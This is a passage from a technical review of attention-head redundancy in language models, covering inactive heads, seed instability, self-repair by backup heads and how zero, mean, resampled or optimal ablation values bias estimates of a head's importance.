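A head can also be active for one kind of text and nearly inactive for another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes such a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Setting its output to zero clearly increased the model's loss on GitHub code but had minimal effect on Wikipedia articles.

The attention weights show how the head becomes inactive. Softmax makes the weights add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing, but it can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, usually the first token in the text. If that token gets a weight of 0.95 and its value vector has length 0.02, while the other value vectors have length 1, the head's output has length at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069. The head in layer 16 attended mostly to such a token on Wikipedia text, but not on code.

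Guo and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a transformer with one layer and one head. The model usually had to predict the next character from the current one, but after any of three trigger characters it had to copy the character before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned the ordinary predictions and the head learned the copying. At positions without a trigger, the head attended to the start of the text and added very little. A test without trigger characters would have made the head look useless, although the model needed it for copying.

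This pattern makes it possible to skip many heads on any one input. *Deja Vu* (2023) ran each input through a language model twice, first recording which heads produced large outputs and then using only those heads. In OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, the second run could leave out up to 80% of the heads on average. Different inputs used different heads, so the result does not show that 80% of heads can be permanently deleted. If each input used an independent random 20% of the heads, ten inputs would together use about 89% of them.

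### Counting inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how many heads are inactive on a typical input. They compared six ways of recognising an inactive head:

| What the score measures | Sign of an inactive head |
|---|---|
| Average attention weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low (the head attends to few tokens) |
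| Length of the first token's value vector | Short |
| Average length of all value vectors | Short |
| Length of the head's result at the last token | Short |
| Average length of the head's results | Short |

They also tested a version of each score divided by its average over the heads in the same layer, which makes 12 scores in total. The best for most models was the relative version of the last one. For a text of $N$ tokens and a layer of $H$ heads, it is

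$$s_h = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert r_i^h \rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_g \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert r_i^g \rVert}$$

where $r_i^h$ is the result vector of head $h$ at position $i$. A head counts as inactive if $s_h$ is below a chosen threshold.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recalculated the scores for every input and zeroed the heads that counted as inactive, so different inputs could lose different heads. Across 14 language models, they could zero an average of 12.2% of heads, with a range of 5.8% to 20.6%, while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, within 1% of its normal level. When they used attention to the first token as the only sign of inactivity, they could zero 4.6%.

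These percentages also depend on the test. The models could lose 21% of their heads within the same limit on questions about everyday physics, and 14% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. The figures may be slightly too high, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the best score and threshold for each model using the same questions on which they report results.

Some of the heads classed as inactive still produce sizeable outputs. In one 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the threshold that marked 15% of heads as inactive on MMLU was 0.457, so a head could count as inactive even if its output was nearly half as long as its layer's average. That model kept its MMLU accuracy with almost 20% of its heads zeroed, so some of the zeroed heads had been adding a good deal to the residual stream. They may have been adding information that MMLU doesn't test.

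The set of inactive heads changed with the input. When heads were judged by their attention to the first token, more than 60% of those in layer 23 of the OLMo model were inactive on MMLU, whereas on the physics questions the inactive heads were concentrated in early layers. With the score based on results, the percentage of inactive heads in each layer was similar across all three tests, but the same heads were not necessarily inactive each time. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fed the model longer and longer pieces of three texts, heads switched between active and inactive.

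The 12% is therefore an estimate of how much of the model's attention goes unused on each question, but the share of heads that could be deleted permanently may be much smaller. The experiments also cover only tests that need a single forward pass, not long written answers, in which errors can build up.

### Different heads survive with different random seeds

Some of the variation comes from sources other than the inputs. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) trained BERT five times on each of nine language tasks. The five runs differed in the random starting weights of the small output layer added for each task. The researchers then removed the heads and feed-forward blocks with the lowest importance scores for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance.

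Different heads survived in different runs, even though the task and test examples were the same. Agreement across the five runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.15 to 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. According to *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Rogers's Gradient article about the experiments, about 70% of heads were unstable in this way. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences between runs could decide which were removed first.

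Prasanna and colleagues also built "bad" subnetworks from the parts that pruning had removed, adding some of the surviving parts at random to match the size of the "good" ones. They reset the weights to their values before task training and trained each subnetwork on its task. The bad subnetworks scored an average of 0.67 out of 1, well below the intact model on most tasks but far above the 0.42 from always giving the most common answer. A randomly pruned BERT of the same size that started from random weights scored 0.52. The 0.15 difference between this model and the bad subnetworks suggests that the discarded parts contained useful information from BERT's original training, although retraining makes it hard to tell how much the intact model had been using them.

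However, the parts that survived in all five runs made up only about 10% to 26% of the model's weights for most tasks, and a model reduced to those parts scored about 10 points lower on average. The Gradient article offers two explanations for why the other parts varied between runs. Most heads may be redundant, or they may contain different information that the importance scores are too crude to detect.

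*Causal Head Gating* found similar instability in newer models when it trained the gates ten times with different random seeds. In at least one run, 84% of heads helped or harmed performance on some task. No more than 1.5% of heads were helpful in all ten runs for syntax, compared with 18% to 38% for maths, depending on the model. A head that looks irrelevant in one run may therefore be part of another set of heads that can do the same job, so a single run is weak evidence that the head is idle.

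### Heads whose removal improves reasoning

Some heads help with one kind of problem and hinder another. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four language models and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, removing head 9 of layer 21 raised accuracy on counting and probability from 63% to 82% but lowered accuracy on precalculus from 66% to 59%. Accuracy across all seven subjects rose only from about 74% to 75%, so the head would look redundant if judged by the overall score alone.

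The large gain came from only seven more correct answers on MATH500's 38 counting and probability problems, and it was the best result from many removals. The table shows how often removing one of the 12 heads in layer 21 changed the model's accuracy in the other six subjects.

| Subject | Accuracy with all heads | Removals that raised it | Removals that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 49% | 11 | 0 |
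| Intermediate algebra | 58% | 6 | 3 |
| Precalculus | 66% | 2 | 9 |
| Prealgebra | 79% | 6 | 4 |
| Number theory | 89% | 1 | 8 |
| Algebra | 91% | 1 | 8 |

In these six subjects, removing a head from this layer lowered accuracy 32 times and raised it 27 times, although Nguyen and colleagues say that removal mostly improves accuracy. The geometry result is also suspicious, because 11 of the 12 heads are unlikely to all make the model worse at geometry. A simpler explanation is that the intact model scored low by chance on the 41 geometry problems, so almost any small change would have raised its score.

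Their second experiment is more convincing because it separates choosing the heads from testing them. They used 1,500 training problems to learn which head to remove for each kind of question, then tested the method on new problems. The method solved more of these than removing random heads did, for nearly every number of attempts allowed per problem. This suggests that the best head to remove depends on the question. Some heads are indispensable. In three of the four models, removing head 3 of the first layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

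### Damage found on a single prompt

Choosing heads by their effect on one prompt can produce results that hold for that prompt only. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The main method sets the outputs of whole attention heads to zero, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes its answer. (Some of the methods in the comparison zero individual weights instead.)

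The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They ranked the heads by how much removing each one made the answer resemble a chosen type of aphasia, as judged by a classifier trained mainly on patients' speech. They then removed more and more heads until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%, and put back any heads whose removal wasn't necessary. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia.

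The same removals hardly ever produced the same type of aphasia on other prompts. The researchers examined two specific types, one with broken grammar and one with fluent but irrelevant speech, and the classifier found the intended type in only one of 184 answers. The removals did still impair the models more generally on other prompts. The models got a median of 4 out of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 before the removals, and 50 of the 54 removals increased the signs of aphasia in longer answers to new prompts.

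The classifier could recognise the two types in answers to new prompts. When the researchers instead added a vector to the residual stream to imitate each type, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of the 153 resulting answers. The problem is probably the search, which tries many combinations of heads and stops as soon as one answer crosses a threshold, so the combination it finds may depend on accidental details of that answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the heads have functions specific to one story, but it clearly shows the risk of judging what a head does from a single prompt.

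### Which inputs a claim of redundancy needs

Michel and colleagues call a head redundant "given the rest of the model", and later evidence suggests that redundancy also depends on the inputs. None of these experiments identifies a large group of heads that stays inactive on every kind of text, and several show heads that are dispensable on one test but important on another. Many heads that look idle are probably useful for some inputs, although the experiments don't show how many.

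Showing that a head is redundant for one task requires a large sample of that task and a second dataset that wasn't used to choose the head. Even if removing a head changes none of the answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, removing it could still change the answers to up to about 1% of such questions, at the 95% confidence level.

To show that a head is redundant in general, researchers need to test it on much more varied inputs, including code, maths, long documents and answers that the model writes out in full. They also need to test several languages, since masking random heads in Llama 3.1 8B damaged arithmetic far more in Swahili than on average across languages. They should report the damage for each kind of input separately, because an average can hide rare functions and opposite effects on different inputs.

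Researchers could find the inputs that a head responds to by running the intact model on a very large and varied collection of text and picking out the passages where the head's output is largest. This would be more efficient than sampling text at random. For the head that Guo and colleagues studied, it would probably have picked out computer code. Researchers could then remove the head and test the model on those passages. If the removal does no damage even there, that is much stronger evidence that the head is redundant than any average score.

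## Does removing a head show what it does in the intact model?

The effect of removing a head can be hard to interpret, even on passages where the head is highly active. Later parts of the model may compensate for the missing head, which hides its importance. Zeroing a head can also give later layers an input they never normally receive. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual input rather than from losing the head's information, which makes the head look more important than it is.

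### Direct, indirect and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A head can raise the correct token's logit directly, by adding a vector that points towards that token, or indirectly, by adding information that later components use.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these routes using definitions from causal inference. Let $h$ be the head's normal output, $\tilde h$ its replacement (such as zero), and $M(h)$ the outputs of all later components when the head outputs $h$. With $y$ as the right token's logit,

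$$\text{total effect} = y(\tilde h, M(\tilde h)) - y(h, M(h))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = y(\tilde h, M(h)) - y(h, M(h))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = y(h, M(\tilde h)) - y(h, M(h))$$

Ablation measures the total effect of removing a head on the model's output. To measure the direct effect, researchers change the head's output but hold the outputs of all later components at their normal values. The indirect effect is the part that passes through those later components. If the final normalisation is also held fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

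Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The direct effect of removing it is −0.5 and the total effect is −0.2, so later components made up for 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this difference as its measure of self-repair.

A head's direct effect on the output misses everything the head does through other components, so it is not a good substitute for ablation. McGrath and colleagues found that early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

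### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. They gave it unfinished sentences with two names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". The model preferred the right name to the other in 99.3% of cases, with an average margin of 3.56 logits (odds of about 35 to 1).

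Three heads in the later layers, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the end of the sentence. Removing all three lowered the right name's lead by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of them had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Two others had copied both names equally, and the last two had tended to copy "John".

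Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) measured how backup heads take over on the same task. Removing the name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backup heads at their normal outputs reduced the lead by another 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups did much of the repair. This extra loss was only about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had gained, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

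Backup heads are easy to miss in tests that remove one head from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of this removal, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 94% when they ranked heads by how much the effect grew once the name movers were missing.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts and measured the change in the logit of the model's top prediction.

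In one example, removing the output of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also compensated by lowering it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed.

In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect on each prompt explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. These figures come from removing whole attention layers, so they are weak evidence of how well the model compensates for losing one head.

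### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time in several models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The models partly compensated for many heads in the later layers.

The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the right token's logit ended up higher than in the intact model. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying the damage by a fixed factor. Rushing and Nanda also noticed that self-repair did not seem to occur for induction heads or the previous-token heads they rely on, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

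Some of the repair came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream's vector shorter, so the number that the model divides it by falls from $S$ to $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If $z$ is the original logit and $d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, then removing a head from the last layer, with no other component reacting, changes the logit by

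$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\, d$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shrinks the vector so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the drop.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough because the raw percentages were so extreme that they limited each one to between 0% and 100%.

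They also traced part of the repair to individual units in the feed-forward blocks. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama 7B, the most helpful unit made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different units helped on different prompts, and many helped by no longer cancelling the head's contribution rather than by taking over its function.

### Cancellation and backup

Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit. In one model, a later unit normally cancels 0.7 of this. In another model, a backup head adds 0.7 only when the first head is removed.

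| Model | First head adds | Later component adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, intact | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cancellation, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The direct effect is −1 and the total effect is −0.3 in both models. In the first, ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution, because most of what the head added never reached the output. In the second, the head supplied the whole logit, so ablation understates its contribution. Researchers have to look at what the later component does in the intact model to tell the two cases apart.

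Recent work suggests that cancellation is common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary forward passes in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven language model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, especially in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. The correction grew and shrank with the previous layer's contribution, so removing part of that contribution should remove part of the correction too. This would look like self-repair to someone who examined only the ablated model.

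Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally happens because removing a signal releases components that were counteracting it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two feed-forward units in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then weakened the units' signal in steps. Of the 81 other components they examined, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, rather than staying flat and then rising, as they would have if they switched on only when the signal was lost. In 52 of them, which the paper calls counterweights, the contribution to the right verdict rose as the signal weakened.

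This is strong evidence for a gradual response on that task, but it doesn't show that backup heads aren't real. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by how its contribution changes, so it need not oppose the right answer in the intact model. They found seven counterweights among the heads of GPT-2 small on the task with two names. In Gong and colleagues' figures, however, the backup heads on that task already favoured the right name before the removal, and favoured it about three times as strongly afterwards. The straight line also held only for signals within the normal range, and deleting a component can push its signal far outside it.

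### Does dropout cause self-repair?

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads came from dropout, since it trains a model to work when parts are missing. But self-repair can develop without dropout, because it also appears in Chinchilla, which was trained with no dropout of any kind, including the kind that skips whole layers.

McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the hypothesis. It does show that self-repair doesn't need dropout, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. Ordinary dropout is unlikely to cause backups for whole heads, though, because it almost never removes all of a head's units at once. The corrections between neighbouring layers don't support the hypothesis either. They were absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be because these models' architectures include dropout.

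A better test would compare models that differ only in dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning trained Pythia models with and without ordinary dropout but did not measure self-repair. A third set of models trained with head dropout would show whether removing whole heads during training produces more backups.

There are other explanations for why models would learn to repair damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would favour models that can work without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer acts to improve a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. If one head fails to copy a name into the draft, a later head that can copy it does so because it is still missing. Neither idea has strong evidence yet.

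### Repair in small and large models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each kind of compensation contributes. It used the same task with two names and zeroed heads that help retrieve the right one. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads with the largest direct contributions triggered 0.97 logits of compensation. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and feed-forward blocks contributing more, 0.32 from heads that normally suppress the right name but now suppressed it less, and 0.14 from normalisation.

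Normalisation therefore accounted for about 14% of the repair in that model. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5% on their task. They replaced a unit's signal with its value for the opposite answer instead of deleting it, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. The importance of normalisation seems to depend heavily on how researchers remove a component.

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, at the point where the removed heads' direct contribution was 0.5 logits in each model. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network added back about 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead was slightly larger than before the removal. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, it added back only about 0.12.

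The same loss can therefore look harmless in a small model and serious in a large one. The large model still had useful backup heads. In a test with a direct loss of about 0.85 logits, the lead fell by only 0.58. It fell by 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues held the backup heads at their normal outputs. But the large model's suppressing heads had much less suppression to release, 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smallest model.

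They also zeroed half of all the heads, using random masks that spared the suppressing heads. When the masks happened to hit many of the most important retrieval heads, some repair still occurred on average, but less in larger models. With more typical masks, repair did not consistently rise or fall with model size. These masks remove many of the heads that might otherwise compensate, so results for small sets of heads may not apply to random masking at high drop rates.

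### When zero is a strange value

Suppose one head adds 5 in some direction whatever the input, and another adds 1 in the same direction if the answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". A later unit outputs the total minus 5, or zero if the total is below 5.

| First head's output | Unit's output for "yes" | Unit's output for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (intact) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (zeroed) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (replaced by its mean) | 1 | 0 |

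The first head looks vital when zeroing it makes the two answers indistinguishable, but useless when replacing its output with its average changes nothing. Both results are correct because the tests measure different things. Zeroing shows that the model needs the constant 5, so deleting the head will break the model unless something else supplies that constant. The replacement test shows that the head's output carries no information about the input.

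Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its mean, rather than with zero, because later components may rely on that mean and because zeroing gave noisy results.

Setting a unit's output to zero can also feed misleading information to the rest of the model. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, so that 4 would be neutral. Zero is on the same side of neutral as the normal output for a false statement, but four times as far away. Zeroing this unit therefore sends a very strong signal that every statement is false, instead of removing the unit's signal. Ahmad and colleagues make the general point that the replacement value in an ablation has an effect of its own, and that most experiments do not control the size of that effect.

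### Mean, resampled and optimised values

Replacing a head's output with its mean can also give the model a value the head never produces. If a head outputs 3 for half of all inputs and −3 for the rest, its mean is zero. The result also depends on which texts go into the average. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name appears twice, but they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated.

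Resampling, used by McGrath and colleagues and by Rushing and Nanda, replaces the head's output with its output on another text. The head really does produce the new value, but that value may contradict the rest of the input. A name mover might add "Alice" to a sentence about Mary and John, so the damage comes from adding a wrong name as well as losing the right one.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of the original information deletion, and the harm from the replacement spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. With $f(x)$ as the intact model's prediction, $f(x, a)$ as its prediction when the component outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ as a measure of how far apart two predictions are, this value is

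$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x, a), f(x))\big]$$

No input-independent replacement can do less damage on average than the constant $a^*$, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants that each do at least as much damage as $a^*$. Any additional damage that zeroing, mean replacement or resampling does must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's heads and feed-forward blocks, again using sentences with two names. As a reference, they replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This tends to preserve everything except the information about the names, but it works only for tasks where researchers can construct such sentence pairs.

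| Replacement | Damage relative to optimal value (median component) | Rank correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing was therefore spoofing. Zeroing also produced the ranking least like the reference. The ratios may be different for the heads that matter most, because the median component probably contributes little to this task. Optimal replacement also does not reveal self-repair. It measures the total effect, so a head with good backups will still look unimportant.

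### Changing where a head attends

Another approach leaves the value and output matrices alone and changes the attention weights, for example by directing all of a head's attention to the first token. Guo and colleagues found that some heads do this naturally when they have nothing to contribute, and the first token's value vector is often close to zero. In a model where tokens can't attend to later tokens, the first token's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same token, the method therefore replaces the head's output with a constant that the head can produce by itself. This is a natural way to switch off heads that already attend to the first token when inactive, but for other heads the constant may be large and unlike their usual output.

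A second option is uniform attention, where the head averages the values at all available positions. The head can no longer select particular positions, but it still passes on general information about the text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) used this method on a small transformer trained on number sequences, to find which heads help it recover from corrupted inputs. Making four, six or all eight heads in one layer uniform hardly affected accuracy, averaged over the choice of layer. This average could hide a large drop in accuracy from changing one particular layer, and even a layer with all eight heads uniform could still move information between positions.

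Pattern-preserving ablation, which Olsson and colleagues used in their work on induction heads, limits compensation by other heads. The researcher records every head's attention weights in the intact model, then runs the model again with one head zeroed and all the others forced to use their recorded weights. This prevents a backup head from taking over by attending to different positions. Later heads can still copy different values, and the outputs of feed-forward blocks and normalisation can still change in response.

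The method can also hide what a head does. If the researcher removes the previous-token head that an induction head relies on but keeps the induction head's attention weights unchanged, the induction head still attends to the right places. The previous-token head then looks useless, although it mainly serves to guide that attention.

### What this means for claims of redundancy

Self-repair mostly makes heads look less important than they are, and strange replacement values mostly make them look more important. These biases can partly cancel out in the same experiment, so a moderate loss of performance is hard to interpret.

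Very small and very large effects are easier to interpret. If zeroing a head does almost no damage, the fact that zero is an unusual output rarely undermines the result, because an unusual output would normally have made the damage worse. Most of the single removals in Michel and colleagues' translation model are of this kind. The model could do without any one of those heads, but some of them may have been doing work that other parts took over after the removal. If zeroing a head does severe damage, self-repair can't explain the result, but it might be due to the loss of a constant that the head normally supplied, or to the zero acting as a misleading signal to later layers.

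Zeroing a head tends to shorten the residual stream more than other replacements do, so normalisation scales up what remains by more and compensates more for the lost head. In one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping it, which made a useful head look harmful.

When random masks remove many heads, it is harder to separate the loss of backup heads from the effect of abnormal inputs on later layers, because both increase with the drop rate. A sudden collapse in performance could come from either. Researchers could distinguish them by applying the same masks twice, replacing the removed heads' outputs once with zeros and once with mean or optimal values. If the collapse came at a much higher drop rate the second time, the zeros probably caused much of the original damage.

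### Models trained with head dropout

Head dropout randomly zeroes heads during training, so later layers learn to work without any particular head. They are then less likely to rely on one head for a constant, as in the example with the threshold at 5. If zeroing a head still damages such a model, the damage is better evidence that the head's information matters.

Training with randomly masked heads may also create more backups, since it rewards a model for working without some of its heads. Zhou and colleagues' DropHead models were less affected by losing a dominant head, and less reliance on constants, more equal heads or better compensation could each explain this. Measuring the other components' direct effects before and after the removal would show how much they had compensated.

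Removing heads from a model trained with head dropout does not show what they do in a model trained without it. Head dropout may spread a head's function to other heads, so a head that is essential in a model trained without dropout may be redundant in one trained with it. The same problem arises if researchers train a finished model further with random head masks to make zeroing fairer. Optimal replacement avoids this because it adjusts the value that replaces the head and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

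Even if a model was trained with random head masking, an ablation test that zeroes a single head would run it under conditions that differ from its training. If a model with 1,024 heads trains at a constant drop rate of 0.1, the chance of a pass with every head present is less than one in 10⁴⁶. During training, the model would almost certainly never run intact or with exactly one head missing. These states would not be completely new, because single layers would often lose one head or none. The mismatch would be greater if the test left out the scaling that training used.
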